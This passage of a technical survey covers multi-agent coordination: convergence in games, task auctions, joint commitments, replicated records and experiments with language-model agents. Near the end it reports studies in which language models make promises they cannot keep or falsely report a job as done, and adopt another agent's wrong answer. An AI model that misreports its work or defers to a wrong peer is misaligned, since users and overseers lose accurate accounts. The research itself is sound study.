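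With everyone on A, $\Phi = 1+2+3 = 6$. After the move, $\Phi = (1+2)+1 = 4$. The drop of 2 equals the fall in the moving agent's own cost, from 3 to 1. The two changes always match, because an agent that switches routes removes the last term of the old route's sum, which is its old cost, and adds a last term to the new route's sum, which is its new cost. Every selfish move therefore lowers $\Phi$, and since there are only finitely many joint plans, the moves must end. Ten agents who all start on A stop after five moves, as $\Phi$ falls from 55 to 46, 39, 34, 31 and 30.

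Monderer and Shapley (1996) called a game a "potential game" if it has a function that tracks each agent's own gain in this way. They proved that every finite potential game is equivalent to a game about shared resources.

The stable state that the agents reach need not be a good one. Suppose two agents share route A, where each agent's cost again equals the number of users, while route B always costs 2. Each agent's cost on A is 2, and neither can lower it by switching. If one switched to B, its cost would still be 2, but the other's would fall to 1.

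The proof also doesn't cover agents that move at the same time. A coin toss helps, as it did in the corridor. If each of the three agents on A moves with probability 1/2, one or two of them leave with probability 3/4, and either outcome is an equilibrium. But agents that adjust their probabilities in large steps can overshoot, as the pumps did. One common learning rule, multiplicative weights, multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its payoff. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) cites a proof that this rule can be chaotic even in potential games with two agents and two actions each.

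### Learning from past play

An agent that reacts only to the last move can easily get stuck in a cycle of moves, so it seems sensible to consider the whole history. In fictitious play, a rule from around 1950, each agent works out how often the other has chosen each action and picks the best reply to those frequencies. In all two-agent zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies approach an equilibrium. Matching pennies is one such game.

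Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play need not converge in other games. In a simple version of his example, two agents each pick 1, 2 or 3. Agent 1 scores a point if the numbers are equal. Agent 2 scores a point if its number comes right after agent 1's, with 1 coming after 3. Under fictitious play, agent 1 copies the number agent 2 has picked most often, and agent 2 picks the number after agent 1's most frequent one.

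Suppose both agents begin with 1 and keep their current number when there is a tie. Agent 1 then picks 1 for 3 rounds, 2 for 11 rounds, 3 for 31 rounds, 1 again for 73 rounds, and so on. Each run is more than twice as long as the one before, so the share of rounds in which agent 1 has picked a given number keeps swinging, between about 13% and 59%. In the only equilibrium, each agent picks each number with probability 1/3.

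A weaker aim is to have no regret. An agent's regret is the average amount it would have gained by sticking to the best single action in hindsight. Several simple rules drive this regret to zero whatever the other agents do. If all agents use such rules, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over joint actions in which no agent would gain by committing to one action in advance.

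Agents with no regret may still never settle. In the matching-pennies cycle, each agent wins two rounds out of four and would also have won two by showing heads every time, so their regret is zero after every full cycle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that this failure to settle is typical of a large family of no-regret rules in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every action some probability. When the agents adjust continuously, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

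For matching pennies and multiplicative weights, a short calculation shows why. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two agents' probabilities of showing heads. As the agents adjust, the product

$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

never changes. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and is smaller everywhere else. Agents that start at $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$ have a product of 0.04 and keep it forever, so they circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

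Even the guarantee about averages can be weak. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that a coarse correlated equilibrium may consist entirely of actions that each have a better alternative, no matter what the other agents do.

### Why no rule works in every game

Decades of failed attempts to find a learning rule that always reaches an equilibrium made researchers suspect that none exists. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved this for what they call uncoupled rules, which let an agent use its own payoffs and everybody's current plans, but not the other agents' payoffs. Without that restriction, the problem is trivial in games with one equilibrium, since all agents could calculate it and move straight there.

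One of their proofs uses three agents with two actions each. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. At the only equilibrium, every agent chooses each action with probability 1/2. If one of agent 3's payoffs rises from 1 to about 1.04, agent 1 chooses its first action with probability 0.51 in the new equilibrium, while the others stay at 1/2.

A rule that converges must leave all agents at rest at an equilibrium, so in the altered game agent 1 stays at 0.51. But agent 1's own payoffs are the same in both games and it may not use agent 3's, so it must also stay at 0.51 in the original game, where it should return to 1/2. The same argument applies to any small deviation by any of the three agents, so an agent that deviates alone does not correct itself. Near an equilibrium that attracts its surroundings, the agents' rates of self-correction must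 have a positive total. Here the total is zero, so some small disturbances grow or at least fail to fade.

The theorem covers deterministic, smooth rules that run in continuous time and use only the current plans. It also requires small disturbances near the equilibrium to die out at an exponential rate. Randomness and a little memory are enough to avoid its conclusion. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium without mixing, if one exists, with probability 1. For example, an agent can repeat its action if nobody changed in the last two rounds and its action was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. If ten agents have ten actions each and there is only one equilibrium, this blind search has to hit it twice in a row, which takes on the order of $10^{20}$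 rounds.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the condition about payoffs. Their theorem applies even to agents that know everything about the game, as long as the rule is continuous, deterministic and without memory. The full proof, in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), uses a game with two agents and three actions each, in which the equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all joint plans does not, a continuous rule cannot draw the whole space onto the loop, just as nobody can shrink a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. Some starting points must therefore lead somewhere other than an equilibrium.

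Almost any small change in the payoffs breaks such a loop into separate equilibria. For games without these coincidences in the payoffs, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. If agents only need to come close to an equilibrium, however, the impossibility is less exceptional, because a random draw of payoffs has a positive probability of producing a game for which it holds. "Close" here means that no agent could gain more than a fixed amount by changing its plan, and the argument works for amounts up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

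Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the exact theorem depends heavily on its demanding definition of convergence, which requires uniform convergence to all the connected equilibria at once. If every run only has to end at some equilibrium, a rule that heads straight for a chosen equilibrium works in every game. But this requires finding that equilibrium first, and no known algorithm does so efficiently for all games. They conjecture that the obstacle is computation, and that no rule with quickly computable steps converges in every game unless finding equilibria is itself easy. The conjecture is open, but they did prove that a rule with such steps that makes steady progress towards equilibrium could not also have an easily computed ranking function, unless two classes of problems, PPAD and CLS, are the same.

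### Rules that work in some games

A designer who knows what sort of game the agents are in can do better. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, let $x$ and $y$ measure how far the agents' probabilities of heads are from 1/2. Agent 1 gains by moving towards $y$, and agent 2 gains by moving away from $x$. If both take a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that pays now, then

$$x \to x + \eta y, \qquad y \to y - \eta x,$$

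and each round multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$. The agents spiral outward.

The extra-gradient method adds a trial step. Both agents work out where the plain rule would take them, check which direction would pay there, and then take the real step from their old positions in that direction:

$$x \to x + \eta(y - \eta x), \qquad y \to y - \eta(x + \eta y).$$

Now each round multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, the factor is 0.81 instead of 1.25, so the agents spiral inward and their plans themselves converge, not only the averages. Milionis and colleagues list this method and the related optimistic mirror descent among several that converge in zero-sum games.

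This does not contradict the theorem about uncoupled rules, which assumes that agents do not know each other's payoffs. As Hart and Mas-Colell explain, an agent that knows the game is zero-sum also knows the other agent's payoffs, because they are its own with the sign reversed.

### Bidding for tasks

Teams of robots often have to divide up tasks without a central dispatcher. The consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009, lets them hold an auction without an auctioneer. Each robot keeps a list of the tasks it holds, in the order in which it took them on. It also records the highest bid it knows of for every task and who made it. The robots then alternate between two steps:

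1. **Bidding.** A robot calculates how much each further task would add to the value of its list. Among the tasks for which this amount beats the recorded bid, it takes the one that adds most. It repeats this until its list is full or it cannot win anything more.
2. **Comparing.** Neighbours exchange records, use time stamps to discard old news, and keep the higher bid for each task. A robot that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it took on later, because it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would do the lost task too.

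The algorithm always settles if tasks have diminishing marginal value, which means that a task never adds more to a longer list than to a shorter one. No robot can ever beat the highest opening bid, because bids can only shrink as lists grow. The robot that made that bid will not drop the task, because the task is first on its list. Once every robot has learned of the bid, the assignment is final. The same argument then applies to the highest bid for the remaining tasks, and so on. If information takes at most $D$ exchanges to cross the network, the algorithm settles $m$ tasks in at most $mD$ exchanges. Choi, Brunet and How also prove that the result is worth at least half of the best possible total if the robots agree on the facts behind their bids.

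Without diminishing values, the auction can run forever. Suppose robot 1 values tasks X and Y at 5 and 4 separately but at 15 together, perhaps because they are two halves of one repair. Robot 2 can do only one task and values X at 6 and Y at 7.

| Round | Robot 1 bids | Robot 2 bids | After comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X for 5, then Y for 10 | Y for 7 | Robot 2 loses Y |
| 2 | keeps both bids | X for 6 | Robot 1 loses X and drops Y |
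| 3 | Y for 4, then X for 11 | keeps its bid for X | Robot 2 loses X |
| 4 | keeps both bids | Y for 7 | Robot 1 loses Y and drops X |

In round 5, robot 1 again bids 5 for X and 10 for Y against robot 2's 7, and the cycle starts over. Robot 1 can make a high second bid only while it holds its first task, and robot 2 can always beat the first bid.

If the two tasks together were worth only 8 to robot 1, it would bid 5 for X and 3 for Y. Robot 2 would win Y, robot 1 would keep X, and the auction would end after one comparison. The same happens if robot 1 may never bid more for a task than it bid for the one before it. That cap stops the cycle, but the robots end up with a total of 12, when giving both tasks to robot 1 would have yielded 15.

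### Guarantees for language-model agents

Several recent papers use the tools above to prove that LLM agents settle on joint plans. These proofs apply only to models that meet the theorems' assumptions.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies agents that divide themselves into teams to answer questions. Team members share their team's value equally, and a division is stable if no agent would rather join another team or work alone. Some of these games have no stable division. In one example, a strong agent gets 0.85 alone and a weak one gets 0.25, while each gets about 0.32 if they team up. The weak agent wants to join when they are apart and the strong one wants to leave when they are together, so neither division is stable, just as no pair of choices is stable in matching pennies.

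Their convergence theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all teams, which makes that total a potential. The theorem also requires agents to move one at a time, answer the same question the same way each time, and reliably recognise the better of two teams. If any two different payoffs are at least $\delta$ apart, an agent may misjudge differences by at most $\delta/2$. Guo and colleagues put $\delta$ at about 0.08, so errors must stay below about 0.04. They measured errors of 0.14 for Claude-3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3, all models from 2024, so the theorem does not apply to any of the agents they tested.

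They offer a second theorem for such agents, which gives only a probability. It counts how many comparisons between teams matter and asks how likely the agents are to answer all of them consistently. In the experiment, six agents faced about 15 comparisons, of which about five were close. With the best prompt, agents repeated their answer 86% of the time on close comparisons and 98% on easy ones. If the answers are independent, all 15 are consistent with probability $0.86^5 \times 0.98^{10} \approx 0.38$. The last factor is the chance that consistent agents reach a stable division, which gives

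$$0.38 \times 0.90 \approx 0.35.$$

The observed rate was 73.2%, well above this bound. But the 0.90 was estimated from the same experiment, so the bound is not an independent prediction. Using the theorem's minimum for that factor, about 0.38, lowers the bound to 0.14.

A more serious problem is that the paper tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, without calculating whether they would gain. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the agents stopped asking to move, and does not show that they had reached an equilibrium of the game in the theorems. The paper's formula for a team's value subtracts a steep penalty for coordination, so with the published skill scores, every agent gets at least 0.51 by working alone and at most 0.19 in any team. The only stable division should then be six agents working alone, yet the teams averaged about two members. The same scores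 also produce payoffs only about 0.003 apart, which would push the permitted error below 0.002.

*From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach with a system called ECON. A coordinating model sends a strategy to several other models, which answer without seeing one another's work, and the coordinator then merges their answers. A small trained network sets each answering model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, and its penalty for repetition. At equilibrium, no change to a model's two settings would raise its expected reward, but the models may still give different answers, or the same wrong one. Part of the reward is for resembling the coordinator's final answer, even if that answer is wrong.

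The proof that training reaches an equilibrium relies heavily on the assumption that training settles only where each network's estimates of future reward are exactly right, which ordinary neural networks do not guarantee. Xie and colleagues also prove that ECON's total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while that of debating models grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The result for debate assumes a zero-sum game in which every fixed plan can be beaten, as in matching pennies. Models discussing a mathematics problem are not playing such a game, because all of them can be right at once. ECON scored 11.2% higher on average than other multi-agent methods across six benchmarks, and used 21.4% fewer tokens than a three-round debate. These results support the method but do not test the theory of why debate should fail.

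Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, prove convergence for a system in which one model splits a task among several workers. They treat the workers' game as nearly a potential game, with an error that depends on how strongly the parts affect one another. But each worker's payoff depends only on its own output, so no worker has a reason to respond to the others, and the group would settle even without a potential function. Two programmers who are each judged only on their own half of a program will stop revising even if the halves do not fit together. The useful part of the theory is a bound on the loss from such a bad fit. The bound grows with the number of workers, the number of others each worker's part affects, and how much harm a bad fit can do.

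The paper has a stronger result about the lessons that workers write into a shared memory. Suppose the same written lesson helps in one environment and does harm in another, and nothing in the text shows which environment the agents are in. A filter that uses only the text must either accept the lesson in both environments or reject it in both, so it cannot improve results in both. Chen and colleagues instead run an outside test and accept a lesson only if the measured error falls. The error is then a ranking function that the system enforces by checking every step. It is sure to fall to zero if useful lessons keep turning up often enough and each accepted one removes a sufficient share of the remaining error.

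The outside test let through 6.2% of harmful lessons in a cooking game for two agents, compared with 34.5% for a filter that used only the text. On 500 software repair tasks, the system solved 72.2% with the test and 58.4% when it accepted every lesson. A single agent scored 70.8% on a public leaderboard, but that was not a controlled comparison. When the outside test is an incomplete set of software checks, the guarantee covers only the score on those checks, and a program can pass them all and still be wrong.

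## Proofs about commitments and shared mission records

At an equilibrium, agents keep to their plans only because nothing better is available. Teammates often need a stronger commitment from each other. If one robot goes ahead to scout a road, the others need it to finish even when a more rewarding task turns up, and to report back if the road is closed.

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) analyses intention through when an agent may drop a goal. An agent has a persistent goal $p$ if it believes that $p$ is false, wants $p$ to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ can never be true, or that its reason for wanting $p$ no longer holds. A robot with a persistent goal of emptying a bin must keep that goal when it notices a nearer bin, but may drop it if it finds the first bin already empty.

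### Goals that a team holds together

Two agents can have the same persistent goal without being a team. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, imagine two drivers, A and B, who set off in convoy, with A leading until B knows the way home. Each intends to do its part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that it doesn't know the way, its goal is impossible, and nothing in the arrangement stops it from speeding off without telling B. Even the possibility of this can break up the convoy, because when A makes an odd turn, B may conclude that A has given up and find another way home.

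Their remedy is the joint persistent goal. It relies on mutual belief, which is like common knowledge except that what the agents believe may be false. A and B have a joint persistent goal $p$ if:

1. they mutually believe that $p$ is false at present;
2. they mutually believe that both want $p$ to become true;
3. until they mutually believe that $p$ is true, that it can never be true, or that the reason for it has gone, they mutually believe that each holds $p$ as a weak goal.

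An agent holds $p$ as a weak goal if it wants $p$, or if it has found out that $p$ is already true or impossible and wants to make that mutually believed. Later versions of the theory add the case where the agent has found out that $p$ is pointless.

The weak goal is needed because one agent may learn the truth before the other. An agent that knows $p$ is impossible cannot keep wanting it, so the joint goal ends at that moment. But the agent still has a duty to tell its partner, and the partner can count on this. B therefore has to signal when it knows its way, and until B signals, A can assume that B is still following. B can no longer drop the goal just because it suspects that A has.

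### When the news may not arrive

Levesque and colleagues assume that a team can always reach mutual belief about its goal. As the two generals problem shows, no number of confirmations can establish mutual belief over a radio that may lose messages. An agent that followed its duty literally would keep confirming confirmations forever, even after both agents had stopped driving. The paper mentions that this can be avoided by building an expiry date into the reason for the goal. If both agents know the date and have accurate clocks, the commitment can end without either sending a message.

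Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, argue that teams need less than mutual belief. In their example, General Y lays traps behind an enemy camp, leaves a soldier to inform General Z, and moves on. Half an hour before Z arrives at noon the next day, Y receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z. Z arrives, hears about the traps, and attacks, and the enemy runs into the traps. The generals win together but never have mutual belief, because Z knows nothing of the plan until noon and Y has given up on it by then.

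Y and Z each had the right beliefs when they acted. When Y laid the traps, she believed that Z would attack, and that when he did he would believe that she had laid them. Friedenberg and Halpern call this action-stamped common belief and show that, in a certain sense, it is necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. Agents that must act simultaneously still need ordinary common belief. Action-stamped common belief also requires some reason to expect the message to get through, which the soldier provided here.

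Tambe gave a more practical reply in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), building joint persistent goals into a program called STEAM. Tambe's earlier simulated helicopter pilots had followed coordination plans written for each situation, and the pilots failed in ways nobody had foreseen. In one run, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

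Under STEAM, pilots start a team activity only after the leader has proposed it and every member has confirmed, and they have to tell the team before ending it. Always sending such messages would be expensive, or dangerous near an enemy, so the program weighs each one. Let $\tau$ be the probability that the others don't already know a fact, $C_m$ the cost of the confusion if they don't, and $C_c$ the cost of a message. Silence has an expected cost of $\tau C_m$, so a pilot speaks only if

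$$\tau C_m > C_c.$$

If confusion is 20 times as bad as sending a message, a message is worth sending whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the others don't know. Pilots flying in clear weather don't announce that they have passed a waypoint, because everyone can see it and missing it does little harm. They do report enemy tanks, even when the others have probably seen them. The calculation assumes that every message sent arrives, and Tambe used only rough values (low, medium and high).

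A scout helicopter that crashes cannot report its own crash, so STEAM also records which roles an activity depends on. If the other agents see that the scout has crashed, they infer that the scouting cannot finish and look for a replacement. If there is none, they return to base. This works because they can see the wreck. Agents that can't tell whether a teammate has crashed or is just slow have to guess which it is.

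### How often to think again

An agent drops a persistent goal when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, but checking takes time. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should check. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by filling them. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every step. Kinny and Georgeff measured each agent's score as a share of the points available. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents overtook them when it changed fast and planning took little time.

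A rough calculation gives the reason. Suppose an agent stops to think every $T$ minutes, thinking takes $c$ minutes, and its goal becomes pointless at random about once every $L$ minutes. Thinking uses up a share $c/T$ of its time. When the goal fails, the agent works on for about $T/2$ minutes before it notices, which wastes a further share $T/2L$. The total is smallest when

$$T = \sqrt{2cL}.$$

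With $c = 1$ and $L = 50$, the agent should think every 10 minutes and loses about 20% of its time. If the world changes four times as fast, it should think every 5 minutes and loses about 40%.

Pollack's replication in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* found a stronger case for commitment. It tested every combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change in a richer version of Tileworld, with 51 trials of each. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest. The committed agent's advantage first grew as the world sped up, because time spent thinking lowered scores more, and then shrank, because the committed agent missed more opportunities. Pollack's filter also let even a committed agent break off its plan for options that looked important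 enough.

Both experiments had a single agent in a world that changed by itself. In a team, when one agent changes its plan, it also changes the world for its teammates, which gives them reason to reconsider their own plans.

### Commitments that others can check

Nobody can directly observe whether an agent has a persistent goal. Early standards for messages between agents nevertheless defined a message's meaning by the sender's beliefs and intentions. As Liu (2026) recounts in *The Civilization Framework*, Munindar Singh objected that no third party could check whether an agent was complying. Singh instead proposed social commitments, which depend on what agents have publicly said and done.

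A social commitment has four parts, written

$$C(\text{debtor}, \text{creditor}, \text{condition}, \text{result}).$$

If a bookseller called Bookie offers Alice a book for \$12, this creates $C(\text{Bookie}, \text{Alice}, \$12, \text{book})$. The life cycle drawn by Singh (2013), in *Bringing Commitments (and Other Norms) to Practice*, runs roughly as follows:

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
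| None | The debtor makes the commitment | Conditional |
| Conditional | The condition comes true | Detached (now unconditional) |
| Conditional | The condition can no longer come true | Expired |
| Conditional | The debtor cancels | Terminated |
| Detached | The debtor cancels, or the result can no longer come about | Violated |
| Conditional or detached | The creditor releases the debtor | Terminated |
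| Conditional or detached | The result comes about | Satisfied |

A suspended commitment is pending until somebody reactivates it. Some commitments have no natural end. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* formalises promises to keep a condition true, such as a room staying below 20 degrees. Agents with such commitments settle as the token ring does, by staying within a set of good states.

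The same event has different effects in different states. Bookie may cancel freely before Alice pays, but cancelling afterwards is a violation. The two parties therefore need to agree on which came first, and messages that cross in transit can make this impossible. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, work through the case:

| Event | Bookie's record | Alice's record |
|---|---|---|
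| Alice receives the offer | Book owed if she pays | Book owed if she pays |
| Bookie sends a cancellation | Nothing owed | Book owed if she pays |
| Alice sends \$12 | Nothing owed | Book owed |
| The cancellation reaches Alice | Nothing owed | Book owed, cancellation too late |
| The payment reaches Bookie | Nothing owed, payment too late | Book owed |

Both agents have correctly applied the same rules to the messages in the order they received them. No message is still in transit, so their records will stay different.

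Neither order is the true one, so Chopra and Singh have the parties decide in advance which event takes priority. If payment takes priority, Bookie must respond to the late payment by committing unconditionally to send the book. If cancellation takes priority, Alice must respond to the late cancellation by releasing Bookie from its commitment. Either rule makes the records match. But under the second, Alice has paid \$12 and both records show that Bookie owes her no book, so a fair protocol would also need a commitment to refund her.

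Other rules cover events that only one party knows about. A creditor who learns that the condition has come true must tell the debtor, and a debtor who has delivered must tell the creditor. The delivery robot whose customer still records the parcel as owed would have to report the delivery. Chopra and Singh prove that their rules keep any group aligned, meaning that whenever a creditor records a commitment, the debtor records it too. They check this only when no message is in transit and every required notice has been sent. They regard it as harmless for a debtor to record a commitment that its creditor doesn't.

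Under these rules, an agent never has to wait for permission. Chopra and Singh rejected acknowledgements because a debtor would then need the creditor's approval to cancel a commitment. The drawback is that the proof assumes every message arrives, and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. If the robot's report gets lost, the customer's agent keeps waiting.

### Why two-phase commit can block

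Some records, such as those of a transfer from bank A to bank B, have to change in both places or in neither. In two-phase commit, a coordinator asks each bank whether it can make the change. A bank that votes yes gives up the right to back out on its own. If both vote yes, the coordinator normally tells them to commit. If either votes no or fails to answer, it tells them to abort.

Suppose the coordinator crashes after bank A has voted yes. Bank A can't commit, because bank B may have voted no. It can't abort either, because the coordinator may already have told bank B to commit. Bank A can ask bank B, which helps if bank B has heard the decision, voted no or not yet voted. But if bank B also voted yes and has heard nothing, the coordinator may have recorded either decision before it crashed, and may even have told the customer. Both banks then have to keep the money locked until the coordinator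 recovers.

The protocol gives up guaranteed termination to preserve agreement. Engineers reduce the risk that it never terminates by storing the coordinator's decision on several machines that run a consensus protocol. The banks can then get an answer as long as more than half the machines work and messages eventually arrive on time.

### Records that merge in any order

Many mission records don't need this much care. Suppose three robots each keep a copy of the set of completed tasks. Their copies are {1, 2}, {2, 5} and {7}. Whenever two robots meet, each replaces its copy with the union of both. All three copies end up as {1, 2, 5, 7}, whoever meets whom first, because unions ignore order, grouping and repetition:

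$$a \cup b = b \cup a, \qquad (a \cup b) \cup c = a \cup (b \cup c), \qquad a \cup a = a.$$

Marc Shapiro and colleagues called records whose copies merge in this way conflict-free replicated data types. Late, duplicated and reordered messages do no harm, and neither does a lost message if the sender's full copy gets through later. Once robots stop completing tasks, the total number of entries missing from the copies is a ranking function. It never rises, and it reaches zero if every copy's contents keep reaching all the others.

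A plain count of completed tasks would not work. The three robots' counts add up to five, although they have completed only four different tasks, and a repeated message would add its count again.

Deleting entries is harder, because if robot 3 gives up task 7 and deletes its claim, the next merge with an older copy brings the claim back. One solution is to keep a second set for withdrawn claims and count an entry only if it is in the first set and not in the second. Both sets only grow, so a withdrawn claim can never return, and robot 3 needs a claim with a new number if it wants the task again. Chopra and Singh do much the same with offers. Each agent keeps a record of every offer that has been made, rejected or cancelled, so an old offer that arrives late has no effect, and Bookie needs a new identifier to offer the same deal again.

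The CALM theorem describes which questions agents can answer from such records without coordinating. Joseph Hellerstein conjectured it in 2010, and Tom Ameloot, Frank Neven and Jan Van den Bussche proved a version soon afterwards. It states that a problem can be solved consistently without coordination exactly when it is monotonic, meaning new information can add answers but never remove them.

The question "Are tasks 1 to 10 all done?" is monotonic, because once the answer is yes, new information cannot change it. "Is there no work left?" is not monotonic if anyone may add tasks, because a new task may still arrive.

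One direction of the proof starts with an agent that answers without waiting for the others. It would give the same answer whether or not another agent holds facts that have not yet arrived. If such facts could make the answer wrong, the group would sometimes be wrong, so the problem must be monotonic. For the other direction, each agent sends all its facts to the others and announces an answer as soon as the facts it has support it. In a monotonic problem, it never has to retract an answer, and once all the facts have arrived, the agents have announced every answer.

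The agents still don't know that they have announced every answer. Later information can overturn the conclusion that nothing more will arrive, so detecting that they have finished generally requires coordination, even when finishing does not.

### Equal copies of a bad record

Merging guarantees only that the copies of the record become equal. Suppose robots 3 and 5 both claim task 7 while out of contact. After they meet, every copy lists both claims, so the record has converged even though both robots are heading to the same task.

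A fixed rule, such as "the lowest number wins", lets every robot work out the same winner from the same record. That is enough if the robots merge their copies before any of them starts work. If two robots have already painted the same part or paid the same invoice, the rule is too late to prevent the duplication. "Nobody else has claimed this task" is not monotonic, so by the CALM theorem no method of merging can make it safe to act on. The robots need to coordinate before acting, for example by asking a single dispatcher or running a consensus protocol. They could also divide up the tasks in advance, but then no robot takes over the tasks of one that breaks down.

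A claim with an expiry time solves that problem, much as an expiry date ends a joint goal. If robot 7 has to renew its claim every ten minutes, another robot can take over soon after robot 7 breaks down. But robot 7 may only be slow, or its clock may be behind, and then both robots could be doing the same work at once. To prevent this, robot 7 has to stop when its claim expires by its own clock, and its successor has to wait after the expiry time for slightly longer than the largest possible clock error.

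### Repair and promises

Records can also describe how things should be instead of what has happened. CFEngine, a program that Mark Burgess began in 1993 to manage large numbers of computers, works in this way. An instruction such as "add this line to the file" adds a second copy if it runs twice. "Make sure that the file contains this line exactly once" has the same result however often it runs and whatever the file contained before. If $f$ is the repair and $x^*$ the desired state, then

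$$f(x) = x^* \text{ for every starting state } x, \quad\text{and so}\quad f(x^*) = x^*.$$

The desired state is a fixed point that the machine reaches from any starting state in one complete repair. An interrupted repair does no lasting damage, because the agent can run it again. But two repairs can conflict even if each is correct by itself. If one agent makes sure that a network port is open and another makes sure that it is closed, the port opens and closes forever.

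Promise theory grew out of CFEngine in 2004. Burgess (2026) states its basic rule in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." A dispatcher that writes "robot 3 will do task 7" into the record has therefore promised nothing. The dispatcher can promise to offer the task, and robot 3 can promise to accept it. Only the overlap between the two promises takes effect, so if a dispatcher offers ten tasks a day and the robot accepts six, their agreement covers six.

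Burgess also says that when a promise fails, the agent that relied on it is responsible and should have arranged an alternative. This is useful advice to a designer, since no agent can force another to keep a promise. But it doesn't guarantee that the work gets done, and an agent with only one possible supplier can't follow it.

Language models often break the basic rule. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of commitment based on Singh's to find promises that an agent could not keep, as distinct from those it could keep but breaks. "A colleague will call you back" is empty if the agent cannot assign work to a colleague. So is "I'll remind you tomorrow" if the program runs only when the user writes. A checker can detect both from the reply and the list of the agent's tools, without waiting to see whether the promises are kept.

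Four small open-weight models received 293 requests of this kind. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models made empty promises or falsely reported the job as done in 45.9% of replies. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%. Telling the small models what they could not do nearly halved their failures, but it made no difference when they had a scheduler, because their remaining failure was promising a reminder without setting one. The frontier model sometimes did this too.

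Liu applies the idea of a shared commitment record to people who each have several AI agents. Each person has one lasting ledger, while agents come and go. Copies of one person's ledger should converge on the same norms and commitments, because a difference between them is an error. Two people's ledgers should instead record what the two have agreed and where they still differ. Stable disagreement is then an acceptable final state, as long as both sides have recorded it.

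An LLM agent that reads a ledger may be sensitive to order even if the merge is not. Liu gave one frontier model questions along with a wrong answer from another agent. When the model had no means of checking, it adopted the wrong answer in 54.2% of trials if it saw that answer first, and in 31.6% if it had already committed to an answer of its own. When it had full means of checking and saw the wrong answer first, it adopted that answer in 4.2% of trials. Liu treats these results as exploratory because a planned check on the model's tool use failed. The prompts for the two orders also differed in length, which may explain part of the gap between 54.2% and 31.6%.

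## Experiments: can language-model agents agree on a number?

The proofs about consensus assume that every agent follows a fixed rule, but an LLM agent may give different answers to the same prompt. A simple way to test whether such agents can still agree is to have them choose a number. In an early study, *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), agents given no instructions about strategy mostly moved to the average of the group's numbers.

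### A game with nothing at stake

Berdoz and colleagues gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, the agents simultaneously proposed numbers with a few sentences of public reasoning, read one another's proposals, and voted on whether to stop. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. Consensus was again valid if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents had agreed on a number that one of them started with.

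Without liars, an ordinary program solves this game in one exchange, for example by having every agent adopt the highest number on the list. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 runs without liars:

| Runs without liars | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that liars may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |
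| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

The warning also roughly doubled the time to agreement. The other prompt says that everyone is honest and that the agents should "trust them!", although the paper describes it as leaving out any mention of liars. The 16-point gap is therefore the difference between a warning and a reassurance, and the effect of the warning alone may be smaller.

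### Why most failures were time-outs

A run can end on a wrong value only if two thirds of the agents vote to stop too early. The agents could see every proposal and were told to vote "stop" only when the honest agents seemed to agree, so a group that still disagreed usually kept going until round 50. In the terms used earlier, these groups mostly kept safety but lost liveness. The impossibility theorem about crashes does not explain the loss of liveness, because every message arrived on time.

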